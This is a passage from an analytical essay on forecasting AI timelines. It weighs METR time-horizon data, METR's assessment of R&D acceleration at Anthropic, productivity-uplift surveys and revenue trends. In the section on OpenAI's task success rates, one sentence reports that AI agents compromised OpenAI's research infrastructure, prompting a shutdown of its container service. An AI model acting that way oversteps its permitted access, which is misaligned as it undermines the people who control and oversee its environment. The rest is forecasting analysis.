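Part of the gap may also come from whose completion times are measured. METR times skilled programmers who are new to the problem, and Naam notes that a specialist might be as much as ten times faster. An OpenAI researcher who knows the company's code might need 16 minutes for a job that would take one of METR's contractors over two and a half hours. If OpenAI's estimates describe such insiders and the full factor of ten applies, the 33-fold gap shrinks to 3.3-fold, which corresponds to a delay of seven months. It is unclear how close OpenAI's estimates are to insider times, so the right correction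 could be anywhere from none to tenfold.

Forecasters can easily count this gap twice. Someone who requires a year-long METR horizon before expecting an Automated Coder may have chosen such a long target because real work is messier than a test. If they also subtract five doublings from the present horizon, they adjust for the same messiness again. Naam acknowledges that the *AI 2027* forecasters used METR's task lengths and said there could be a significant gap. Their dates may still be wrong, but a 100-fold gap doesn't mean their forecast is off by a factor of 100.

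Naam's choice of 80 percent reliability also matters. If an AI has a 4-hour horizon at 50 percent, a 1-hour horizon at 80 percent and a *β* of 1, but 15 percent of the requests it gets are impossible because the researcher described the job badly or a tool was broken, its measured 50 percent horizon falls to 2.8 hours. Its 80 percent horizon falls to 15 minutes, because the AI now has to succeed at 94 percent of the possible requests to reach 80 percent overall. Naam was right to correct for this, but a small mistake in the correction would change the answer a lot.

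### Is the gap widening?

OpenAI's two groups of tasks allow a rough check. Treating them as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the midpoints on a logarithmic scale, and putting the success rates into METR's formula gives:

| Horizon on OpenAI's tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% reliability | 51 minutes | 2 h 13 min | 5 months |
| 80% reliability | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

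The 80 percent horizon barely grew, as Naam says. The 50 percent horizon doubled about every five months, only a little slower than the four-month trend on METR's tasks. The 80 percent row is much less reliable because, with just two groups, estimating it requires extending the curve to tasks about ten times shorter than any in the calculation. It still matters because Kokotajlo's target for an Automated Coder is an 80 percent horizon.

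At 50 percent reliability, the gap was smaller to begin with. GPT-5.2, OpenAI's best performer on METR's suite last winter, had a horizon there of about six hours, or seven times the 51 minutes. If METR's horizon then doubled every four months, the gap would have widened only to a factor of about nine by October. In March, Greenblatt estimated in the Redwood Research essay that horizons were only two or three times shorter on randomly selected tasks inside AI companies than on METR's tasks, and he saw no sign that the gap was growing rapidly.

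All these growth rates could be wrong if researchers changed what they asked the agents to do. OpenAI warned about this in November, according to the Russian technology site iXBT (*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, 2026). If researchers hand over harder work as they come to trust the agents, the success rates understate progress. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found some evidence of such a change among individual users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The share who submitted at least one request that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first part of 2026.

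That is weaker support than it sounds, because people who send many more requests are more likely to send at least one long one, even if their typical request hasn't changed. OpenAI also reports success separately for each task length, so longer tasks alone wouldn't lower the figures. For the choice of tasks to lower them, researchers would have to be giving the agents harder tasks of the same length.

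A change in the mix of work may instead have raised the agents' success rate. OpenAI's September report noted marked growth in the use of agents to monitor training runs, and monitoring is the work at which they succeed most often. If agents succeed at 79 percent of monitoring jobs and 40 percent of everything else, an increase in monitoring from a tenth of the work to three tenths would raise overall success from 44 percent to 52 percent without any improvement in the AI. OpenAI could remove most of this doubt by giving old and new models the same sample of past requests.

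The period from June to October was also short and unusual. At METR's pace, task length would double only once in four months. On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the container service it uses for training, then restored it with significant new restrictions. Agents working under those restrictions may have failed more often for a while. So Naam has good evidence that AI is less reliable on real tasks than METR's chart suggests, but weak evidence that the growth rate is permanently lower.

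### Where horizons are longer than METR's

Greenblatt's 50 percent horizons are 20 times longer on easy-to-check software tasks. That difference equals 4.3 doublings, or 17 months of progress at four months per doubling, and it runs in the opposite direction from Naam's gap. The advantage is much smaller at high reliability. For the end of 2026, Greenblatt expected 50 percent horizons of years to decades on such tasks but 90 percent horizons of only hours or days.

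A program marks METR's tasks, but they aren't in the easy-to-check group because on many of them the AI has to submit an answer without seeing that program. Greenblatt distinguishes tasks that an AI can check for itself while it works from tasks that only the people training or testing it can check. He thinks this difference matters more than whether testers can check a task easily. An AI replacing an existing program, for example, can check its own work by comparing its version with the original thousands of times.

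Greenblatt tried this on two software projects that he thought would take people 3 to 30 years of work. After he spent an hour or two writing instructions, the AIs did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work, although the code was poor. He also gave an AI a research problem that was easy to check, improving something that people had already optimised heavily. It made between a few days' and just over a week's progress. It was bad at finding ideas and at deciding which ones deserved time, and mostly kept tweaking what it had.

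Little of today's AI research is as easy to check as the software projects. Greenblatt's examples of research that is easy to check include writing a faster version of an experiment from an exact specification, building straightforward internal tools, and testing prompts against a cheap benchmark. Most other research needs either expensive experiments or good judgement about what to try and how to read the results. He therefore expected AI that was very good at easy-to-check work to speed companies up moderately until something else held them back. Forecasters shouldn't apply the 20-fold figure to a whole research job.

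Horizons differ just as much between subjects. In the METR note, Kwa reports that they are about as long in mathematics as in software but 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use, partly because AIs perceive the screen poorly. That gap is five to seven doublings, or up to 27 months at four months per doubling. It matters little for an Automated Coder, which can do most of its work through text commands. But it could easily determine when Top-Expert-Dominating AI arrives, because that AI must be able to automate 95 percent of remote jobs. Task length also doesn't predict success everywhere. On SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between what a job paid and whether the model could do it, although pay should roughly reflect the hours involved. Kwa wrote that he still didn't know why there was no correlation.

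### Research without an answer key

In METR's November update, models did badly on the tasks that depend on judgement. Newsroom America explains that such work might lag because much of the progress in coding and mathematics has come from reinforcement learning, which is harder to use when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction.

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from AI as Normal Technology, describes a more realistic test. Researchers gave AI agents the main research questions from two unpublished AI papers, as written down by the papers' authors, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing and model use. The papers' authors reviewed the results and rejected both.

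The agents dropped their most ambitious aims within the first day, and they finished with hours left and less than half of the model budget spent. Their automated reviews found many of the faults the experts later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing direction. An AI that works this way wouldn't do much better with six weeks, and its time horizon on coding tasks could double several times without fixing the problem.

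Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the submissions. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Even so, giving up on promising ideas after looking at poor data is a weakness that METR's original suite could hardly have revealed.

### What should move the forecast

The open-ended failures should push back forecasts for a Superhuman AI Researcher more than forecasts for an Automated Coder, because the definition of an Automated Coder allows it to lack research taste. Forecasters who expected the two milestones to arrive within a few months of each other have the most reason to update. If much stronger models still fail these tests in late 2027, that would be a reason to push the research milestone back further, even if METR's chart has stayed on trend.

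For the Automated Coder, the present gap should lengthen a forecast only if the forecaster had assumed that METR's horizons apply directly to work inside a company. At 50 percent reliability and four months per doubling, a seven- to nine-fold gap adds about a year, though some of that may disappear once both measurements use the same human completion times. Adding twenty months seems too much unless the forecast requires 80 percent reliability. A forecaster who had already set a very long target horizon to allow for messy work shouldn't add anything for the gap's present size.

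Slower growth on real work would be stronger evidence against an early date. If the 50 percent horizon on OpenAI's tasks keeps doubling every five months, and the success curve keeps the shape it had in October, agents should complete about 48 percent of four-to-eight-hour tasks by April 2027. If the doubling time has lengthened to ten months, they should complete about 41 percent. A change in the mix of tasks could easily produce a seven-point difference, so forecasters would need several reports, preferably from more than one company, to justify a much later date.

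Greenblatt's result should shorten forecasts of when AI will do large, well-specified software projects. It should shorten an Automated Coder forecast by less, because much of a company's engineering has no quick, easy test. Another doubling on METR's chart would be a much weaker reason to bring the Automated Coder date forward than a rise from 25 percent to something like 80 percent on code for running finished models, on the same kinds of request and without people stepping in.

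## Measuring whether AI is speeding up AI research

Evidence about AI's effect on AI research helps forecast how quickly AI will improve from the level that benchmarks measure. Suppose an Automated Coder is seven doublings of the time horizon away and each doubling takes four months, for a total of 28 months. A time horizon twice as long as expected would cut the wait by four months. If AI has started to make progress 1.5 times as fast, the wait drops to about 19 months, and it drops further if each better AI speeds up the research behind the next one. The 19-month figure holds only if the four-month doubling time is based on data from before the speed-up.

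### Why twice the productivity isn't twice the progress

Suppose a research team typically spends ten days on a project, with five days spent planning, writing code and discussing results, and five spent waiting for experiments to finish. If AI doubles the speed of the team's own work, the project takes seven and a half days, so research moves 1.33 times as fast. Even if AI did that work instantly, the experiments would still take five days, so research could be at most twice as fast.

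A more productive team can get more out of the same computers by dropping weak experiments earlier or catching bugs before they ruin a run. Economists often model this with a formula in which output depends on labour and compute, and more of one can partly make up for a shortage of the other. If the two matter equally, output rises with the square root of labour with compute fixed, so doubling labour multiplies output by about 1.41.

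The table shows how many times faster research goes for a given uplift, with the amount of compute held fixed.

| Uplift | Waiting takes half the time | Waiting takes a fifth of the time | Square-root formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| 12 | 1.8 | 3.8 | 3.5 |
| Unlimited | 2.0 | 5.0 | Unlimited |

Larger training runs also contribute to AI progress, and faster research doesn't make the chips for them arrive sooner. Suppose half of past progress came from growth in training compute, and compute keeps growing at the same pace. Research would then have to contribute three times as much as before to double the overall rate of progress, since 0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.

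### METR's investigation at Anthropic

The most thorough attempt to measure the effect is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5. METR staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says this was equivalent to about two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse the data.

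Anthropic let METR see scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and training efficiency, headcount, internal surveys, counts of merged code, and spending on AI agents. METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic withheld relevant information in a few cases, and the interviews excluded some particularly sensitive topics.

METR then gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose whether they depended on redacted material.

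The main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate depends partly on models that the public couldn't use. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, which finished training between July and October 2026. Mowshowitz notes that including the recent internal models raised the estimate to 1.9 from the roughly 1.7 that Anthropic had published earlier.

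Other versions of the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The result depends partly on when the faster period is assumed to have begun. When Anthropic released Mythos Preview in April, its own scores implied a 1.9-fold acceleration if the break came at Claude Opus 4.5, and 4.3-fold if it came at Opus 4.6, a few months later. The second figure is higher because a steep final increase has more weight when the "after" period contains little else.

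METR's overall judgement also drew on the interviews and the redacted data. Most of the staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. The team still had internal disagreements. METR had expected a smaller number because research gets harder as people use up the easy improvements, and because much progress depends on growth in computing power. A pilot survey in METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) counted a more than threefold increase in the rate of progress as rapid acceleration. Anthropic would be below that threshold on METR's central estimate of 2, and about at it if the figure were 3.

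### What could make the estimate too high

Outsiders can't repeat the analysis. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted this in a reply included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that explaining exactly what was driving the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and help other companies go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. He added that Anthropic planned to publish its own analysis in the following weeks.

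Mowshowitz thinks the public evidence is the weaker part of the case, which may well be true if Anthropic removed whatever would most help a rival. But METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. Forecasters should treat the figure of about 2 as the judgement of a well-informed outside group, giving it more weight than a company's announcement but less than a measurement that someone else could check.

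The estimate also covers only well-specified tasks. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report METR's caveat that progress may have sped up only on tasks where a program or a language model can grade the answer. The pace could double on those tasks while research judgement keeps improving at its old rate. This is a serious limit for forecasting a Superhuman AI Researcher and a smaller one for forecasting an Automated Coder. METR also offered some evidence in the other direction, noting that growth in AECI had sometimes understated growth in real-world effects.

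Anthropic's earlier progress may have been faster than it looked. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4 times. As possible explanations, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may be too low or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If Anthropic's true growth before October 2025 was 36 percent faster than measured, the same recent growth would be only 1.4 times the earlier rate.

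A related possibility is that Anthropic was catching up. Its models used to trail on the index, and a company that is behind can improve quickly by adopting methods its rivals have already shown to work. If so, the burst should fade once Anthropic reaches the front. Continued fast growth through 2027, or a similar acceleration at a company that had been leading all along, would count strongly against this explanation.

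### How much of it comes from AI

METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80 percent. If progress is twice as fast as before, adding 80 percent of the increase to the old rate gives an AI-attributable speedup of 1.8 times. Dividing the increase proportionally instead gives 2 to the power 0.8, or about 1.7 times. If progress is only 1.3 times as fast and AI caused half of the increase, the first method gives 1.15 times. Forecasters who use METR's result in a model of automated research need the AI-attributable figure, which is less certain than the overall one because it combines two guesses, the overall speedup and AI's share of it.

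The 80 percent applies to October 2026. METR thought other causes had probably played a large role in late 2025, when the acceleration began. New training methods can accelerate progress without any AI running a research project. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that three of four measures of AI capability had accelerated, apparently because of the shift to reasoning models. The fourth, which gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

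The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano have suggested that Anthropic is progressing faster because it is putting more into research. But inputs to AI research have been rising for years, and that growth already contributed to the earlier rate of progress. Rising inputs could explain an acceleration only if they grew faster after October 2025 than before, or reached a level where they had a larger effect. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. The remaining candidates are researchers, compute for experiments, data and AI agents, and if the cause is AI agents, then AI is speeding up AI research.

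If Anthropic spends ten times as much on running agents, both explanations are partly right, because its inputs have risen and AI is also speeding up the research. Progress that depends on buying more agent time slows when the budget stops growing, whereas better agents can do more research with the same budget. Figures for spending on agents and for what each dollar achieved would help distinguish the two, but the public version doesn't include them.

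METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. It considered limits on algorithms, training compute, experiment compute and data, but it changed its view several times as it received more detailed information, and it wasn't confident in its conclusion. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that conclusion. Staff told METR that the speed-up came mainly from AI helping people, with few fully autonomous contributions so far. This is a reason to be cautious about extrapolating, because some bottlenecks may not limit progress until AI does much more of the work.

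### A threshold at a factor of two

METR also published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on the same day. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models of July 15 were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was more hesitant in the private version. The company's central estimate was just under 2, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but it also called it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR used numbers from the private version to calculate that one leading indicator implied an acceleration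 by a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The gap between 1.97 and 2 is far too small to measure, so whether a safety rule with a threshold of exactly 2 takes effect will depend on small choices in the analysis. The wording also matters to forecasters, because someone who read "not yet by a factor of 2" in August could reasonably have pictured 1.3 or 1.5, and would then have been surprised by a November report that mostly matched what Anthropic already believed.

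### OpenAI's pretraining loss

In November, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reported a different kind of evidence, the loss its models reach in pretraining. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text. Loss falls as these predictions improve. On material kept out of training, the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and OpenAI says its models are now below 0.8. If these losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 37 percent. A model with a loss of 0.76, the level at which OpenAI says its run of mathematical results began, would give it about 47 percent.

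OpenAI's loss began to fall much more steeply in 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. Standard scaling laws, which describe how loss falls as training compute grows, would suggest a slower decline.

Scaling laws predict a slowdown because each tenfold increase in compute removes a fixed share of the loss that remains above some floor. If that share is 30 percent and a model starts 0.30 above the floor, three successive tenfold increases lower its loss by 0.09, 0.063 and 0.044. If compute grows steadily, the line on the chart should flatten. It would steepen only if a company increased its compute faster or used better algorithms or better data.

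Loss can start falling much faster without AI as a whole improving faster by the same factor. Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same despite coming out almost three years apart. OpenAI's models improved enormously in those years, mostly through later stages of training and the move to reasoning. Because the earlier rate of improvement in loss was close to zero, dividing the 2026 rate by it produces a large multiple, however useful the new pretraining turns out to be. The timing of the drop also depends on which models are on the chart, since GPT-4.5, a larger model, scored about as well as GPT-5.5.

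The measurement is also open to doubt. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the published figures may not correct for that. Longer tokens each leave more to predict, which would raise the loss of later models and hide some progress in the middle of the series. OpenAI admits that the set of withheld material is small. Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve might be an artifact of measurement; Mowshowitz doubted this but didn't rule it out.

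The loss data are weaker evidence of a feedback loop than METR's findings at Anthropic. The Free Press Journal reports that OpenAI attributes the 2026 acceleration mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, and only partly to automation. OpenAI also says AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models. Both companies have sped up, but apparently for somewhat different reasons, since METR ruled out faster growth in training compute at Anthropic. The OpenAI data are good evidence that pretraining progress has sped up, but only slight evidence that it will keep accelerating by itself.

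### From 19 percent slower to 12 times as productive

Direct measurements of uplift vary widely. The lowest comes from an experiment METR ran in early 2025, in which experienced programmers did some tasks with AI and some without. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI (interval 2 to 39 percent; METR 2026), which corresponds to an uplift of 0.84. This result applies to early-2025 tools and a particular group of developers, and is now mainly of historical interest.

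Lifland and colleagues summarize the follow-up as finding an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2. METR considered the new data very weak evidence about the size of the effect. It had cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and people who expected AI to help them a lot were less willing to take part because they would have had to do some tasks without it. Timing had also become unreliable for developers who ran several agents at once, since there is no obvious way to say how long each task took when several are done in the same hour. METR believed from talking to participants that AI was helping them more than it had a year earlier.

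People who estimate their own uplift give higher figures. In a May survey by METR (2026), the median participant reported that AI had increased the value of their work by 1.4 to 2 times and its speed by 3 times. METR expects speed to overstate value, which can happen when people use AI to do extra, less valuable tasks. Suppose AI lets someone complete four weeks' worth of tasks in a week, but three weeks' worth are extra tasks that are a quarter as valuable as their normal work. Their output would be four times as high but only 1.75 times as valuable.

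In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic staff estimated on average that AI made them 4 times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interprets such a figure strictly. Anthropic would have to be indifferent between having its current AI and having no AI but technical employees who each did four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in every hour. Greenblatt thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's AI was that useful. Employees were probably answering an easier question, perhaps how long their recent output would have taken without AI.

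By autumn the figure had risen to around 12 for people using the best internal model, twice what staff had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. The number comes from interviews and informal Slack polls. METR (2026) had already questioned this kind of evidence in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report's survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of the sample size, the framing of the questions and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers.

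In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls that "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. Kwa (2026) nevertheless argues that the increase implies that coding agents alone give the company's researchers an uplift of more than 2x, if each line is as good and as concise as before. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree.

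The result depends heavily on how much of a researcher's output depends on code. If coding counts for a third of the job in the earlier formula, producing 8 times as much code doubles total output, because the cube root of 8 is 2. If coding counts for a fifth, total output rises by a factor of about 1.5. The assumption about quality seems harder to defend, since an agent can produce three functions where a careful engineer would have written one.

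| Evidence | What it measures | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| METR's trial, early 2025 | Time on assigned tasks | 0.84 |
| METR's follow-up | Time on assigned tasks | 1.04 to 1.2 |
| METR's survey, spring 2026 | Self-reported value | 1.4 to 2 |
| Anthropic's survey, April 2026 | Self-reported productivity | 4 |
| Merged code at Anthropic, second quarter of 2026 | Quantity of code | 8 |
| Polls and interviews at Anthropic, autumn 2026 | Self-reported productivity | About 12 |

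Part of the rise down the table is real, and part comes from changes in what people measured. The later rows also come from a company whose staff have better models than the public and far more computing power to run them.

An uplift of 12 is consistent with METR's finding that progress had only doubled. If waiting for experiments takes half the time, as in the first column of the earlier table, an uplift of 12 speeds up research 1.8 times. Under the square-root formula, an uplift of 4 would be enough to double its speed. If the staff are right about the 12 and experiments are a hard limit, Anthropic already has most of the acceleration it can get without more compute. If the staff are exaggerating and the true figure is 4, there is a lot more to come, because under the square-root formula going from 4 to 12 would raise the speedup from 2 times to 3.5. Doubting the self-reports is therefore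 not enough reason to forecast slower progress.

### The expenditure horizon

METR has also tried to measure how well AI does research without people. Its expenditure horizon is the budget at which an AI and a human expert achieve the same improvement. The AI achieves more than the expert on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. Measuring budgets in dollars makes it possible to add together wages, the cost of running the AI and the cost of the experiments.

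The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the first test, which used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. In 82 recorded steps since May 2024, volunteers have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under 2. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and had an AI estimate the effort behind each step. Both methods gave about 16 hours of work, mostly on ideas that failed, for each 1 percent of extra speed. At $150 an hour, that is about $2,500.

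Six AI models then started from a record set in March 2026, with up to $10,000 to spend on each run. Their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise. GPT-5.5 gained about 1 percent and Opus 4.8 about 1.5 percent. The contest's maintainer thought about 70 percent of the AIs' ideas could in principle go into the project, although many weren't very original.

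A horizon of $3,300 equals about 22 hours of an expert's time. This estimate could easily be off by a factor of two, because METR was very uncertain about how much human progress costs. If each 1 percent costs people $5,000, an AI whose gains level off at 1.5 percent stays ahead until spending reaches about $7,500. The starting point was also unusually hard to improve, because dozens of people had already looked for improvements, and newer models may do better.

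Despite those problems, the result helps put the reports of 12-fold productivity in context. Staff can get enormous help from an AI that would run out of good ideas after a few thousand dollars' worth of independent research. METR heard much the same at Anthropic, where AI mostly assisted people. If expenditure horizons rose tenfold within a year on several research problems, that would be strong evidence that AI was becoming more capable of independent research.

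### Extrapolating uplift

In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues developed a forecasting method based on uplift so that they could rely less on guesses about the target horizon and superexponential growth. Coding uplift has a more natural target because an Automated Coder is already defined in terms of how useful AI is to a company's engineering.

Their simple version tracks uplift minus one. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so subtracting one leaves only AI's contribution. If that contribution grows exponentially:

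months to Automated Coder = doubling time × log₂((target uplift − 1) ÷ (present uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a target uplift of 20. On these estimates, AI's contribution (the uplift minus 1) has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

The doubling time came largely from Anthropic's surveys, in which coding uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. The uplift above 1x therefore rose from 0.25 to 3, which is 3.6 doublings of about two months each. Mythos Preview's capabilities were unusually far above the trend, and correcting for that lengthened the doubling time to about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo then raised it to 5 months because Lifland and Greenblatt thought growth was slower.

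The growth in these surveys' estimates is safer to use than their level. If employees always report twice AI's true contribution, the estimated doubling time is still correct. It is too short if the exaggeration is growing, which could happen as agents produce more work that nobody would have bothered to do by hand. METR's May survey suggests slower growth. Participants estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, looking back, and 2 times as valuable in March 2026. AI's reported contribution therefore rose from 0.3 to 1, doubling about every seven months. They forecast 2.5 times for March 2027, which would be slower still.

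| Change to Kokotajlo's estimates | Months to Automated Coder |
|---|---|
| None | 21 |
| Target of 32 instead of 20 | 25 |
| Present uplift of 4, as in Anthropic's April survey | 13 |
| Present uplift of 1.04, the bottom of METR's follow-up | 44 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 15 |
| Doubling time of 7 months | 30 |

The full AI Futures Model gives a median target of 32, which the group thought slightly too high because the model doesn't account for the fact that AIs can do coding tasks less efficiently than people. Using 32 instead of 20 lengthens the expected wait for an Automated Coder by only about four months. Present uplift affects the wait far more, and the evidence on it is the most conflicting. The wait would be about four months if the autumn reports of 12 are taken as a measure of coding uplift, but nearly ten if the uplift is half that.

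### Revenue

The other new method uses AI companies' revenue to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder will need. Revenue has an advantage over surveys because customers lose money if they overestimate what AI does for them. Todd adds in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that fierce competition probably keeps prices below the value customers get. He found that frontier companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew by a factor of 3.2 in 2024, 4.7 in 2025 and an annualized 8 in early 2026. Revenue takes two years to grow tenfold at the 2024 rate and 13 months at the 2026 rate.

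Much of that apparent acceleration comes from adding two companies together. OpenAI's revenue had been growing 3 to 4 times a year and Anthropic's about 10 times. If OpenAI starts with 90 percent of the total and grows 3.5 times a year, while Anthropic starts with 10 percent and grows 10 times a year, the total grows 4.2 times in the first year, 5.1 times in the second and 6.6 times in the third, even though neither company's growth rate has changed. The trend also has to slow eventually, because a company can't multiply its revenue by 10 every year for long before it reaches the limit of its customers' budgets. A forecaster therefore has to choose both the growth rate and the revenue that would correspond to an Automated Coder, and the second choice is about as open to judgement as the target time horizon was.

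Lifland and colleagues got quite similar dates from horizons, uplift and revenue, and found this somewhat encouraging. The agreement would be more encouraging if the methods were independent, but all three estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs, then use the same model to predict when a company will have that much. If that model's forecast of effective compute growth is a year too optimistic, all three dates will still agree but will be about a year too early.

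## Combining the evidence into a revised forecast

The problem of shared inputs came up on a larger scale in November 2026. METR published its report on Anthropic on November 5, and over the next three weeks forecasters, bloggers and podcast guests argued for earlier dates by citing the report or each other. A reader who treated every argument as a new observation would have become far too confident.

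### One update per source

Suppose a forecaster gives a 20 percent chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that an SAR will arrive by the end of 2027. Two reports come out, each three times as likely to appear if an SAR is coming by that date as if one is not. If the reports rest on separate evidence, the ratios multiply to 9 to 1 and the forecast rises to 69 percent. If both rest on the same benchmark scores, anyone who had seen the first report could have predicted the second whether or not an SAR is coming by then, so the combined ratio is only 3 to 1 and the forecast rises to 43 percent.

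Most pairs of reports share some, but not all, of their evidence. The right ratio for the second report is how much more likely it is in the fast world, given the first report. If the second report is based on the same scores but also on interviews with some engineers, that ratio might be 1.5, which would raise the forecast to 53 percent.

The informal polls in which Anthropic's staff reported 12-fold productivity are a real example of a single piece of evidence that a reader could meet in three documents. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence in its report. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, and the blogger Karthik Tadepalli then each wrote an explainer of the report that used the 12-fold figure to argue that AI's help could account for all of the faster progress. Tadepalli later took back much of that argument in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026).

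Opinions can be double-counted too. In *Timelines are getting crazy short*, Häggström (2026) describes shortening a forecast because of recent events and then finding "further fuel" in an interview with Paul Christiano. But Christiano's case relies heavily on AI's run of mathematical proofs and on the past year's faster progress, which Häggström had probably counted already. Christiano's view may still deserve some extra weight because he sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and may have seen evidence that outsiders haven't. That would justify a likelihood ratio somewhat above 1, but not a second full update.

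Forecasters can find shared sources by supposing that a dataset is wrong and checking which conclusions would no longer hold. If Anthropic's internal scores were badly off, METR's estimate would be unreliable, as would every date derived from it. OpenAI's pretraining results would be unaffected.

### From METR's figures to a 1.7-fold acceleration

The AI Futures Project published its revision on November 10. Lifland and colleagues began by separating AI's contribution from everything else that might have sped up Anthropic. METR had estimated that the company's scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the increase. The simplest way to combine the two is:

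AI-attributable acceleration = 1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7

Even if AI caused exactly 80 percent of the increase, METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for the overall acceleration would imply a range of 1.4 to 2.4 for the acceleration due to AI. If AI caused only half of the increase, the central figure would be 1.45.

According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a report from a Chinese news site, the group put 1.7 in context by using its model to reproduce the *AI 2027* scenario, in which progress reaches that speed around April 2027. By that measure, reality was about five months ahead of the scenario. In August, however, Lifland and colleagues had found reality moving at only 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace. The two findings are compatible because the August comparison combined many measures, while the November one used only AI's effect on the speed of progress. The November comparison therefore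 doesn't show that the whole scenario was running early.

A speed-up of 1.7 times surprised the group because it requires much more than making employees 1.7 times as productive. If half of progress comes from larger training runs, research has to go 2.4 times as fast for the overall pace to reach 1.7. Under the square-root formula, that takes an uplift of about 5.8. In August Kokotajlo had put coding uplift at 2, with AI's contribution doubling every five months, which would bring the uplift to only about 2.5 by mid-November. The full model is more complicated, but this helps explain why even his version gave less than a 4 percent chance of a 1.7-fold acceleration by then.

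### What each method predicts

Lifland and colleagues then estimated when an SAR would arrive in several ways.

| Method | Main input | Predicted date for an SAR |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in research taste in a straight line | Recent pace of progress | July or September 2027 |
| Extend self-reported labour uplift exponentially | Staff reports | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | A graph published by Anthropic | Late 2027 |
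| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the capabilities index | Staff reports | December 2027 |
| The same, assuming no meaningful automation a year ago | Recent acceleration | July 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's toy model | Assumes a software-only singularity | Some time in 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, filtered to match 1.7 | METR's estimates | February 2027 |

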